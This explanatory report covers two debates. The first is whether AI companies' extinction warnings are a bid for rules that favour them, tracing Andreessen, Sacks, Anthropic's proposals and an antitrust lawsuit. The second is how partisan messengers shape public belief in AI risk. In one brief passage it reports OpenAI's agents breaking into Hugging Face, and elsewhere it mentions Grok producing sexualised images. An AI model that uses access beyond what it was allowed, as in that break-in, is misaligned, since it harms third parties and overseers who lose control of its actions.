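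In the survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, AI researchers rated existential risks from AI as less likely than voters did. The researchers had all published at leading machine-learning conferences, but only 120 of the 8,000 invited agreed to take part, so they may not represent the field. The survey can't show which group was right. Researchers may see technical obstacles that voters miss, or they may play down risks that their own work creates.

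Although these experts were less alarmed, they did not trust the industry more than voters did. Only about 15% of them would leave technology companies to manage AI's risks, compared with about 26% of voters.

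## Are the companies' warnings a bid for favourable regulation?

AI companies have asked for some rules that could protect them from smaller competitors, but since 2023 most have lobbied harder to avoid or soften binding rules than to get them. Anthropic is the main exception, and the state laws it supported put most duties on very large companies. The charge that it wants to shut out rivals became more plausible in 2026, when it proposed compulsory testing of advanced models and Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver.

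Some critics accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which is a separate charge from hype. They think the companies are trying to get laws that favour established firms and burden their rivals.

### How a warning could protect a company from competition

In the usual account, a company warns that AI could cause a catastrophe and then proposes that the government license developers or test their models. Complying costs a small company about as much as a large one, so it hurts small companies more. Some rivals give up and others never start, leaving the company that gave the warning with more customers and more freedom to raise prices.

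A warning can win a company favourable regulation only if it persuades officials, which it can do whether or not it is true. The company then needs enough influence to get the rules it wants, because legislators who take talk of extinction seriously might pass something much harsher, such as a ban. The cost of complying must be mostly fixed, so that it burdens smaller rivals more, and the rules must apply to those rivals. Finally, the company has to gain more from weaker competition than it loses through inspections, disclosure and delayed releases. This last condition is hard for Anthropic to meet, because its main competitors, OpenAI and Google, can also afford to comply.

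Suppose that complying costs every company $10 million a year. The table compares that cost with the revenue of a start-up, a medium-sized company and Anthropic, whose revenue in August 2026 was running at $65 billion a year according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, companies under $500 million exempt |
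|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | None |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $65 billion | 0.015% | 0.015% |

An exemption spares start-ups, the companies the burden could ruin. A company just above the limit still pays 130 times as large a share of its revenue as Anthropic, but that share is 2%, which would put few companies out of business.

Exemptions based on revenue do less to protect open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The developers can't then recall copies or monitor how people use them. A law requiring either would in effect ban open weights for every company it covered, even one as rich as Meta.

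A company can also profit from a law it supported for honest reasons, so evidence that a rule favours Anthropic would not show why Anthropic supported it.

### Who has made the charge

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known version of this argument in June 2023, a week after the CAIS statement on extinction risk. Andreessen (2023), *Why AI Will Save the World*, divides the people calling for AI rules into "Baptists", who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and "bootleggers", chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source competition. The terms come from the economist Bruce Yandle, who used them in 1983 to explain laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays, which pleased both preachers and illegal sellers.

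Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, because the Baptists are naive about how laws get written. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks later grew much larger, and he blames their influence over the law. Their growth is weak evidence for this, since they might have grown as much or more without the Act.

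In October 2023 two AI researchers made similar accusations. According to Business Insider, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, said that large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source developers. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the industry's regulation. LeCun thought that Hinton and Bengio were sincere but were helping the companies' lobbyists, like the "Baptists" in Andreessen's account.

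Republican officials took up this accusation after Trump returned to office. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a huge established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. That October, David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

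Sacks was replying to an essay by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted by 404 Media). Clark said the attack perplexed him because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*), and the dispute about AI rules began to look partisan.

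Critics on the left also distrust the companies' proposals. Bender and Hanna argue that the warnings distract from present harms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition could make AI's dangers worse, but objected to an industry regulating itself. He pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He concluded that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power.

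Critics on the right mainly fear an alliance between big companies and big government. Andreessen said after the 2024 election that Biden officials had told him not to bother funding AI start-ups, because a few large companies would work closely with the government and dominate the field. This is his account of private meetings, but it helps explain why he treats AI regulation as a threat to competition. He wants fewer rules. Critics on the left fear that corporations will write weak rules for themselves, and they want stricter ones written by officials who don't depend on the industry.

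If Andreessen is right, we would expect the leading companies to lobby for strict rules that small rivals can't afford to follow. The critics on the left would instead expect the companies to welcome regulation in speeches, then lobby to make it voluntary, vague or cheap to comply with.

### What the companies lobbied for

Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 is the best early evidence for Andreessen's version. He proposed a federal agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also said he opposed regulatory capture (Fortune, 2023), and argued that the rules should exempt start-ups and open-source projects below that level.

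The threshold addresses only part of the objection. It would have protected a small company that built small models, but not one that hoped to catch up with OpenAI. A start-up might have struggled to raise money if investors knew it would need a licence to compete with the leading companies.

Two years after calling for licensing, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He may have changed his mind about the danger of delay, or noticed that the new administration disliked licensing. Either way, OpenAI did not campaign steadily for a licence that would keep competitors out.

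In 2024 the companies had a chance to support a binding law, California's Senate Bill 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and could have been sued over catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and Google objected to much of it. Altman and Hassabis had signed the CAIS statement the year before. Their companies' objections are hard to explain if the two men had warned of extinction to get strict regulation, although the companies may have preferred one federal law to different laws in each state.

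Andreessen's firm also opposed the bill, even though the bill applied to almost none of the start-ups the firm might fund. Start-ups often build on open-weight models that larger companies release, and opponents feared that liability under the bill would discourage those releases.

Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency from the bill and to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. They accepted much of this, and Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic had used its influence to weaken enforcement, which a company seeking a barrier against rivals would be unlikely to do. Its conduct fits the left's complaint better, although it may also have sincerely thought the enforcement clauses were badly designed.

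The following year Anthropic endorsed Senate Bill 53, California's law on openness about safety protocols. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Amodei replied to Sacks in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), pointing out that the law was written to exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

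The exemption is strong evidence against what Sacks said about this law. Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller companies that train very large models still have lighter duties, such as reporting serious incidents. But very few start-ups can afford to train such models, and writing a report costs little compared with training a model. The argument about customers is weaker, because Anthropic can want thousands of start-ups to buy its models without wanting any of them to build a competing one.

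The companies' spending does not suggest a united campaign for regulation either. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic about $0.7 million, while Meta spent about $24 million on all its interests. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch and pay for Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Two years earlier, Andreessen had accused AI executives of using government to crush start-ups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports safeguards on AI.

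### Anthropic's federal proposal

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly supported laws that made companies disclose what they were doing. In June it published a legislative proposal that went much further. Amodei compared it in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. A qualified outside body would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. Companies would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

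Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. This proposal does give the capture argument more support. Testing before release causes delay, which may hurt a company more than paperwork does, and a start-up waiting for approval has fewer other sources of revenue than Google. A fixed threshold of computing power would also cover more companies over time, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

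Open-weight developers have the most to lose from regulation. A company that publishes its weights can't meaningfully protect them from theft, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. In July Amodei said that open and closed models should face the same tests if they were capable enough, with exemptions for less capable models from start-ups and universities, according to Quartz (2026). Under the same tests, Anthropic could still pass by adding safeguards to a model it controls, while an open-weight developer could fail because users can remove them. If the danger is real, however, that difference is a reason for the rule, because a test for biological weapons would be worth little if it ignored how easily people could remove a model's safeguards.

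Sacks and Amodei argued about this in public in August 2026. The investor Gavin Baker had criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks had repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X. He wrote that libertarians in Silicon Valley tend to assume all regulation leads to capture, while others see it as a limit on corporate power, and that who is right depends on what a rule contains. He said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the leading companies and helped smaller ones. Kahn reports that Sacks then compared a regulator to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long waits for approval that would handicap the United States against China. Sacks also wrote that advanced AI was "too powerful to centralize".

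Kahn mostly sided with Amodei. San Francisco has strict health rules, which large chains probably find easier to follow, yet it has more than 3,000 restaurants. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but restaurants are cheap to open. AI is closer to aviation, where a few manufacturers dominate the market for large aircraft and the cost of designing a plane is an obstacle with or without a regulator. Amodei expects AI to concentrate economic power because of the computing it requires. Rules could add to that concentration, but they would not be its main cause.

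Government power over releases would also be a risk for Anthropic. The Trump administration restricted Anthropic's newest models for about two weeks in the same month that the company published the proposal. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that officials feared people could get around the models' security safeguards, and had to use export-control law because no AI safety law existed. A permanent power to block releases would make it easier for a hostile administration to restrict the company's models again. Amodei's proposal calls for protection against political favouritism, but Anthropic could not be sure that this protection would work.

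Trump and Sacks disagreed about what strong rules would do to AI companies. In September, while rejecting a slowdown, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought regulation would entrench the companies. The same rules can't do both, though mild rules might entrench the companies and harsh ones might ruin them.

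Sacks also told the companies that they faced enormous product liability if their systems enabled a damaging cyberattack, and he accused them of wanting an approval process that would replace liability lawsuits. Approval processes have limited lawsuits in other industries. Since a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, makers of medical devices that went through the strictest federal approval process have been protected from most injury claims under state law. The measures Amodei listed in June don't include immunity from lawsuits, but a later bill could.

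### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

Antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and recognised that antitrust law could make his plan illegal. He asked the government to help the companies talk to each other, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

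Republican officials reacted angrily. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, speaking only for himself, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that asked for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he called the regulations "barriers to entry" that would protect established companies. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down if they wished, but not to pretend they needed a waiver "so you can form a cartel".

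Ferguson was right to consider the two requests together. Companies that agreed to slow down would normally help their competitors, since Meta or a Chinese developer could use the time to catch up. A slowdown would be much safer for the leading companies if the government also held everyone else back. Amodei's plan includes both parts, because he proposed agreements with other countries and rules for the whole industry. But anyone who sincerely wanted a slowdown would also need both, because slowing down a few companies would achieve little if the others carried on at full speed.

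*Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) quotes two Republican senators who objected for somewhat different reasons. Ted Cruz of Texas accused the companies of wanting to "lock in our monopoly status" and keep innovators from challenging them. Josh Hawley of Missouri refused to let "three or four" of the most powerful companies in history collude. Cruz has long argued for light regulation of AI, while Hawley has sponsored bills to regulate it strictly. Hawley's distrust of corporate power is closer to Karpf's position than to Andreessen's, so the two versions of the charge do not divide neatly by party.

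How suspicious the request looks depends on what the waiver would cover. Customers would lose little if companies could share test results and methods for keeping models under control, but letting companies also agree on how quickly to improve their products would restrict what they compete on. Amodei called the waiver narrow, but his plan included limits on the rate of unchecked progress. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

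The companies may not need a new antitrust exemption for most safety work. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Evan Miller identifies several existing legal routes, which offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Amodei may simply have been cautious, since a company that misjudges antitrust law can face enormous damages.

He had some reason for caution. On 18 September, six days after his essay, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and that this would make their subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the subscribers' lawyers built the case from the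 executives' public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for one.

The plaintiffs also cited the letter that lab employees signed in July, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to competitors slowing down together, but not to one company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for rules or an exemption.

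To win in court, the companies' accusers would have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Three executives publicly praised Amodei's essay on the day he published it, but people can endorse the same idea without promising each other anything. Conspirators also seldom announce their plans and ask the government for permission. But openness is no defence if an agreement existed, and the speed of the executives' praise may lead a court to ask whether they had talked beforehand.

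Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, accepts the companies' warning of extinction and uses it as a reason not to trust them. He warned that AI "will quickly spin out of human control and could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies govern its safety.

### Does a selfish motive make the warning false?

Rowley's position is consistent, because a company can exploit a real danger. In 2009 Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, supported a law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Competitors called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", since limits on advertising would make it harder for other brands to win over Marlboro's customers. They may well have been right about the company's motive, but suspicion of Philip Morris was a reason to study the details of the law, not to doubt that smoking causes cancer.

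Andreessen accepts part of this, writing that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives". He then argues that AI can't want to kill anyone because it is not alive. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI's agents, which are not alive, have broken into Hugging Face.

Motives matter more when outsiders can't check the evidence. If Anthropic describes a frightening ability in a model it has not released, the public has little evidence beyond the company's word, and a financial interest is a good reason to discount it. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence because the target was a separate company and METR, an outside evaluator, investigated it. Constantin reports that Sacks also questioned METR's independence. Under Amodei's June proposal, the testers could be a government agency or private organisations authorised by the government. If companies chose and paid the private testers, those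 testers might become lenient to keep their clients, as credit-rating agencies did before the financial crisis. Critics on the left have more reason to worry about that arrangement than Sacks does.

Many people who warn about AI don't work for the companies, but Andreessen suspects them too. He argues that anyone who is paid a salary or grant to raise fears about AI is probably a "bootlegger", meaning someone who supports regulation for personal gain. By that standard almost every expert has a motive, including Andreessen, whose firm invests in companies that new rules might burden. *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'* (Lazzaro, 2023) made the same point about investors who opposed regulation.

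A more serious difficulty is that some money for AI safety campaigns comes from investors in the AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Yet the institute later called for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would stop Anthropic and its competitors from building what they are working towards. An investor who cared only about his shares would be unlikely to support that. The regulatory capture argument is therefore much weaker against people who want a ban than against those who want licences.

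### Which voters believe it?

The best polls on trust in AI companies include no direct question about regulatory capture. Politico asked whether the warnings were marketing. CBS News asked whether the companies were promoting AI to gain power, and large majorities of both parties said they were. The charge that the companies are seeking regulatory capture could therefore appeal to many Democrats and Republicans, though wanting power is not the same as wanting rules that hurt competitors.

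Some indirect evidence suggests that Republican voters don't share Sacks's conclusion. In the Annenberg survey of June and July 2026, only 9% of Republicans thought the government had done too much to regulate AI. If most of them saw regulation mainly as a gift to big companies, that share would presumably have been higher. But Annenberg finished the survey before Amodei asked for his waiver, and probably few voters had heard of the dispute with Sacks by then.

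A pollster could test both versions by asking whether AI companies support safety rules in order to weaken smaller competitors, and then asking those who say yes what the government should do. Some might want fewer rules, as Andreessen does, while others might want stricter rules that the companies had no part in writing.

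## Does it matter who gives the warning?

Research on other issues suggests that the messenger matters, but no published experiment appears to have measured how much it matters for warnings of extinction from AI. Americans often take their views from leaders they already support. Among the people who warn about AI, Elon Musk is far more popular with Republicans than with Democrats, and half the country does not know who Dario Amodei is.

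### How people take cues from leaders

An elite cue is a signal to supporters from a party leader or trusted figure about what people like them think. Most people who hear a warning about AI cannot check the evidence themselves, so they may accept or discount the warning based on whose side the speaker is on.

The political scientist John Zaller set out the standard account of how political messages change opinions in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, people first have to receive a message, which depends on how closely they follow politics. They then accept it unless they realise that it conflicts with their values or loyalties, and inattentive people often don't know enough to realise this. The chance that a message changes someone's opinion is therefore the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received. People answer poll questions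 from whichever accepted ideas come to mind first.

Suppose that only Democratic politicians warn about AI. The table uses invented numbers to show how Republicans might respond.

| Republican's attention to politics | Receives the warning | Accepts it if received | Changes opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Now suppose Democrats at every level of attention accept the warning 80% of the time. Among people who pay little attention, 8% of each party would change their minds, so there would be no partisan gap. Among the most attentive, 72% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans would. If leaders of both parties gave the warning, attentive Republicans would have no reason to resist it and the gap would mostly disappear. Zaller found this pattern in opinion on the Vietnam War. Attentive liberals and conservatives both supported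 the war while political leaders did, and they divided after the leaders did.

The model fits the polls of 2023, when Democrats and Republicans gave the same answers about extinction and neither party's leaders had made it their cause. It also fits a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), when AI was not yet strongly polarising and party leaders had not taken strong positions on it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* describes a similar situation among American legislators between 2017 and 2022, when even fairly controversial AI rules had support in both parties, partly because legislators had no established party line to follow.

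Voters may still have been ready to divide along political lines. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. People's beliefs about whom AI would help or hurt economically already lined up with their politics, which politicians could exploit. But those beliefs concerned prices and jobs, and people who expect to lose their jobs to AI don't necessarily expect it to kill anyone.

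Gabriel Lenz, another political scientist, studied whether voters choose candidates for their policies or choose policies to match their candidates. A single poll can't distinguish the two, so in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) he used survey data from repeated interviews with the same people. In the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed it. Voters who learned the candidates' positions during the campaign seldom switched candidates as a result. They tended to adopt their preferred candidate's position.

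If the same is true of AI, many voters will form a view of its dangers after they learn what their party's leader thinks. In September 2026 President Trump said that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen", as Stanciuc reported. Days later, 42% of Republicans were unsure whether they approved of his handling of AI, according to *Trump and AI* (2026), so many had probably not yet associated AI with him.

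Lenz also found that voters judge leaders on performance, such as the state of the economy, without waiting for a cue. An AI disaster with obvious victims might therefore change public opinion even if party leaders played it down.

### The climate precedent

Climate change is the best-studied case of a scientific warning that became a party issue. In the late 1990s, roughly half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, according to the sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans thought so. The scientific evidence grew stronger over those years, so it can't explain why Republicans became less convinced.

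Jon Krosnick and colleagues recorded part of the change by surveying Americans before and after the autumn of 1997, when the Clinton administration campaigned for action on global warming ahead of the Kyoto climate conference. National opinion barely moved overall, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it.

People can also react against the other side's leaders. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage of climate change and found that Democratic politicians appeared in it more often than Republicans, and that Republican doubts tended to grow after Democrats spoke. Al Gore, the Democratic candidate for president in 2000, was for years the most famous person warning about the climate. If Merkley and Stecula are right, a prominent Democrat who campaigned on extinction risk from AI could make Republicans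 less likely to believe in it. Studies of this kind can't fully rule out that politicians were following their voters, though the timing in 1997 makes that less likely.

AI differs from climate change in ways that could slow or prevent the same split. Oil and coal companies had strong reasons to cast doubt on climate science, and some paid for campaigns to do so. The heads of the leading AI companies, by contrast, have signed warnings about AI. Republican politicians also disagree with one another about AI far more openly than they did about climate change after 2008, as the dispute between Josh Hawley and David Sacks shows. Limits on fossil fuels threatened jobs in many Republican areas, whereas slowing AI might protect jobs.

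Other differences from climate change make AI easier to argue about. Nearly all climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but most AI researchers consider extinction from AI unlikely. A politician who dismisses the danger can cite Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who agrees. AI has also become a national issue in about three years, so voters have had little time to form their own opinions before hearing from their leaders.

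### Elon Musk

Musk is the only well-known person warning about AI whose popularity with each party has changed enough to compare with opinion on the warnings. The figures below come from The Dispatch's *Elon Musk Favorability Over Time By Party* (2025).

| Date | Democrats favourable | Republicans favourable | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 31% | 63% | −32 |
| February 2023 | 20% | 61% | −41 |
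| November 2024 | 15% | 79% | −64 |
| February 2025 | 13% | 75% | −62 |

In March 2023, when Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause, three times as many Republicans as Democrats liked him. If his name had a large effect, Republicans should have been more receptive to the warning. A Morning Consult poll from the following month is a rough test of this. Before answering a question about existential threat, respondents read that Musk and Steve Wozniak wanted a pause. Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers.

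This is evidence against Musk's name having a large effect, but it isn't conclusive. Everyone Morning Consult polled saw the names, and without them Democrats might have been more concerned than Republicans. Wozniak's name may also have reassured people who disliked Musk. Two months later, YouGov found Republicans 10 points more supportive of a pause than Democrats. Musk might have contributed to that, but Republicans were also warier of AI in general.

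Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, spent more than $250 million to help elect him and then led the administration's cost-cutting effort. He continued to raise AI risk, and in August 2024 he supported California's Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill that OpenAI and Meta opposed. But by February 2025, 82% of Democrats viewed him unfavourably, including 68% who viewed him very unfavourably. Among all adults, 50% viewed him unfavourably. *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) reported a similar share, 54%, the same month.

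In June 2025 Musk and Trump quarrelled in public over a spending bill. According to The Hill's *Musk favorability among Republicans drops after Trump feud*, the share of Republicans who viewed Musk favourably fell from 76% to 67% in about a week, and the share who viewed him unfavourably rose from 18% to 28%. His ratings fell in nearly every political group, so the quarrel did not win back Democrats.

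AP-NORC's *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (2025) reports that opinion of Musk and Trump had changed little since April, but AP-NORC interviewed people while the two were still quarreling. In the same survey, 64% of Republicans still liked Musk, down 3 points, but the share who liked him *very* much fell from 38% to 26%, according to the Ohio news site Mahoning Matters. When Musk then proposed a third party, only 11% of Americans said they would consider supporting it, according to YouGov's *What Republicans think of Musk and Trump*. Many Republicans evidently liked Musk but were unwilling to follow him away from Trump.

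Musk was already unpopular nationally when he backed a slowdown. In November 2025, 35% of Americans viewed him favourably and 53% unfavourably, according to YouGov's *People and groups in the news* (2025). Silver Bulletin's *How popular is Elon Musk?* (2026) put his average net rating (favourable minus unfavourable) at −18.6 in early March 2026, down from −7.9 a year earlier. Two recent polls in that average gave net ratings of −6 and −27, so comparing his ratings from different pollsters can be badly misleading.

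Musk's products also make him an awkward advocate for safety. In May 2026, Slingshot Strategies asked people about sexualised images of women and children that his chatbot Grok had produced. Outrage was the most common response, at 34%, and many respondents blamed Musk personally.

In September 2026 Musk agreed with Amodei that the industry should slow down, and Trump dismissed the idea two days later. Republicans had heard opposite views from two men whom most of them had liked. Lenz's evidence suggests that more of them would follow Trump, because he leads the party. That fits YouGov's poll for The Economist the next week, in which Republicans were much less likely than Democrats to call AI's risks very serious, even though most Democrats disliked Musk. The poll doesn't isolate Musk's influence, because Amodei and Altman had given the same warning on the same day.

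### Geoffrey Hinton and trust in scientists

Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and has no AI company to promote. Pollsters seldom ask about him by name, so trust in scientists is the closest measure of how each party might receive his warnings.

Republicans trust scientists less than they used to. In April 2020 the Pew Research Center found that 91% of Democrats and 85% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public's interest. By October 2024 the figures were 88% and 66%. The gap grew from 6 points to 22, mostly during arguments over Covid-19. Still, far more Republicans trust scientists than trust the heads of AI companies. An ordinary Republican who knows only that Hinton is a famous scientist would probably listen to him.

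More attentive Republicans may know that Hinton has taken sides politically. In March 2025 he called for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to expel Musk, who he said was damaging American scientific institutions. That November he discussed AI in public with Senator Bernie Sanders. Zaller's model implies that such details should matter most to people who follow politics closely, so Hinton's warning might divide attentive Democrats and Republicans but affect less attentive people in both parties about equally.

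### Dario Amodei and Sam Altman

Listeners have a reason to discount Amodei and Altman that has nothing to do with party, because both run companies that could gain from the warnings. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. She expects an independent scientist to warn about it 60% of the time if it is serious and 10% of the time if it isn't. After hearing a scientist's warning, she should revise her estimate to:

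(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 40%

She also expects an executive to warn 60% of the time if the danger is serious. But she thinks there is a 40% chance that he would do so even if it weren't, because warnings attract attention and investment. His warning should therefore raise her estimate much less:

(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 14%

A listener can pay little attention to an AI executive's warning without thinking he is lying. If she believed that warnings cost companies business, she might find him more convincing than a scientist.

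Many Americans don't need to trust the leaders of AI companies to share the fear that Amodei and Altman have stated. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% with none at all. Another 24% had some or a lot of trust, but only 3% had a lot. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% of adults had both this concern and little or no trust in the leaders.

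Young adults are especially distrustful. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an August poll that asked more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. Of those polled, 70% did not trust Musk and 69% did not trust Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35%. Gallup (2026) found a similar age pattern in trust of businesses in general. Nationally, 27% trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, while among adults under 30 the share fell from 30% to 20% in a year. Republicans were the most trusting political group.

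Altman is better known than Amodei, but only 8% of respondents had a very favourable opinion of him in a January 2026 poll published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. That April, Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) found that 50% of 2,000 adults were not familiar with Amodei, 24% had no opinion either way, 12% viewed him favourably and 13% unfavourably. His name alone could not have given most people a cue, although the publicity in September must have made him better known.

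In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which scores the reputations of prominent companies, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. Axios reported that the gap had grown to 12 points by 2026. The Harris Poll (2026) describes a wider reversal across technology companies, which had better reputations among Democrats than among Republicans in the previous decade. Altman had appeared beside Trump to announce the Stargate data-centre project, and Democrats may have concluded that he was on Trump's side.

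Anthropic's scores differed by only 1 point between the parties, even though the company had infuriated the Trump administration earlier in 2026 by refusing to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Slingshot Strategies found that people in both parties praised the refusal, which suggests that Republicans were not simply following Trump. Some may not have known about his anger, and others may dislike government surveillance enough to ignore it. Cues from political leaders are evidently weaker when they conflict with something supporters already believe.

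A good reputation doesn't necessarily make a company's warning more alarming. A Republican who thinks well of OpenAI may believe Altman's warning about the danger but also trust him to deal with it.

### Signatories from both parties

Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser and later a Biden White House official, both signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. Their signatures made it harder to dismiss the call for a prohibition on superintelligence as one party's project. Evangelical leaders and a retired admiral also signed, and they could reach conservatives who distrust Bannon.

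Such signatures can also persuade because they are unexpected. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert showed mathematically why advice can be more informative when it goes against the adviser's known bias. Bannon was criticising an AI policy that Trump supported, so a Republican might think he had a good reason. But he had attacked technology billionaires for years, so his signature was less surprising than one from, say, Sacks would have been.

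A list of signatories can persuade people only if they see the names they trust. Bloomberg's headline named Prince Harry and Hinton, so a Republican who read no further would not have known that Bannon had signed. Those who read on would have found both Bannon and Rice. If people react more strongly against opponents than in favour of allies, seeing both names could reduce support in both parties.

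Climate campaigners tried something similar in 2008. Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, and Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker, appeared together in a television advertisement and agreed that the country should act on climate change. Republican opinion continued to move against action. In 2011, while running for president, Gingrich called the advertisement one of the dumbest things he had done. A messenger from each party may not be enough if taking part hurts one of them politically. Bannon and Rice held no office in 2025, so they risked less by taking part, but they also had less power to set their parties' positions.

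Concern about extinction from AI rose by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans between March 2025 and spring 2026. An effective cross-party appeal could explain this, but so could alarming news that reached both parties, and few Americans are likely to have read the statement.

AI safety groups have also begun to recruit messengers with no obvious politics. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who usually made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips learned how to talk about rogue AI. These video makers could reach people who ignore political news, whom Zaller's model treats as hard to reach but easy to persuade. But those viewers might become suspicious if they found out that a campaign had coached someone they watched for book recommendations.

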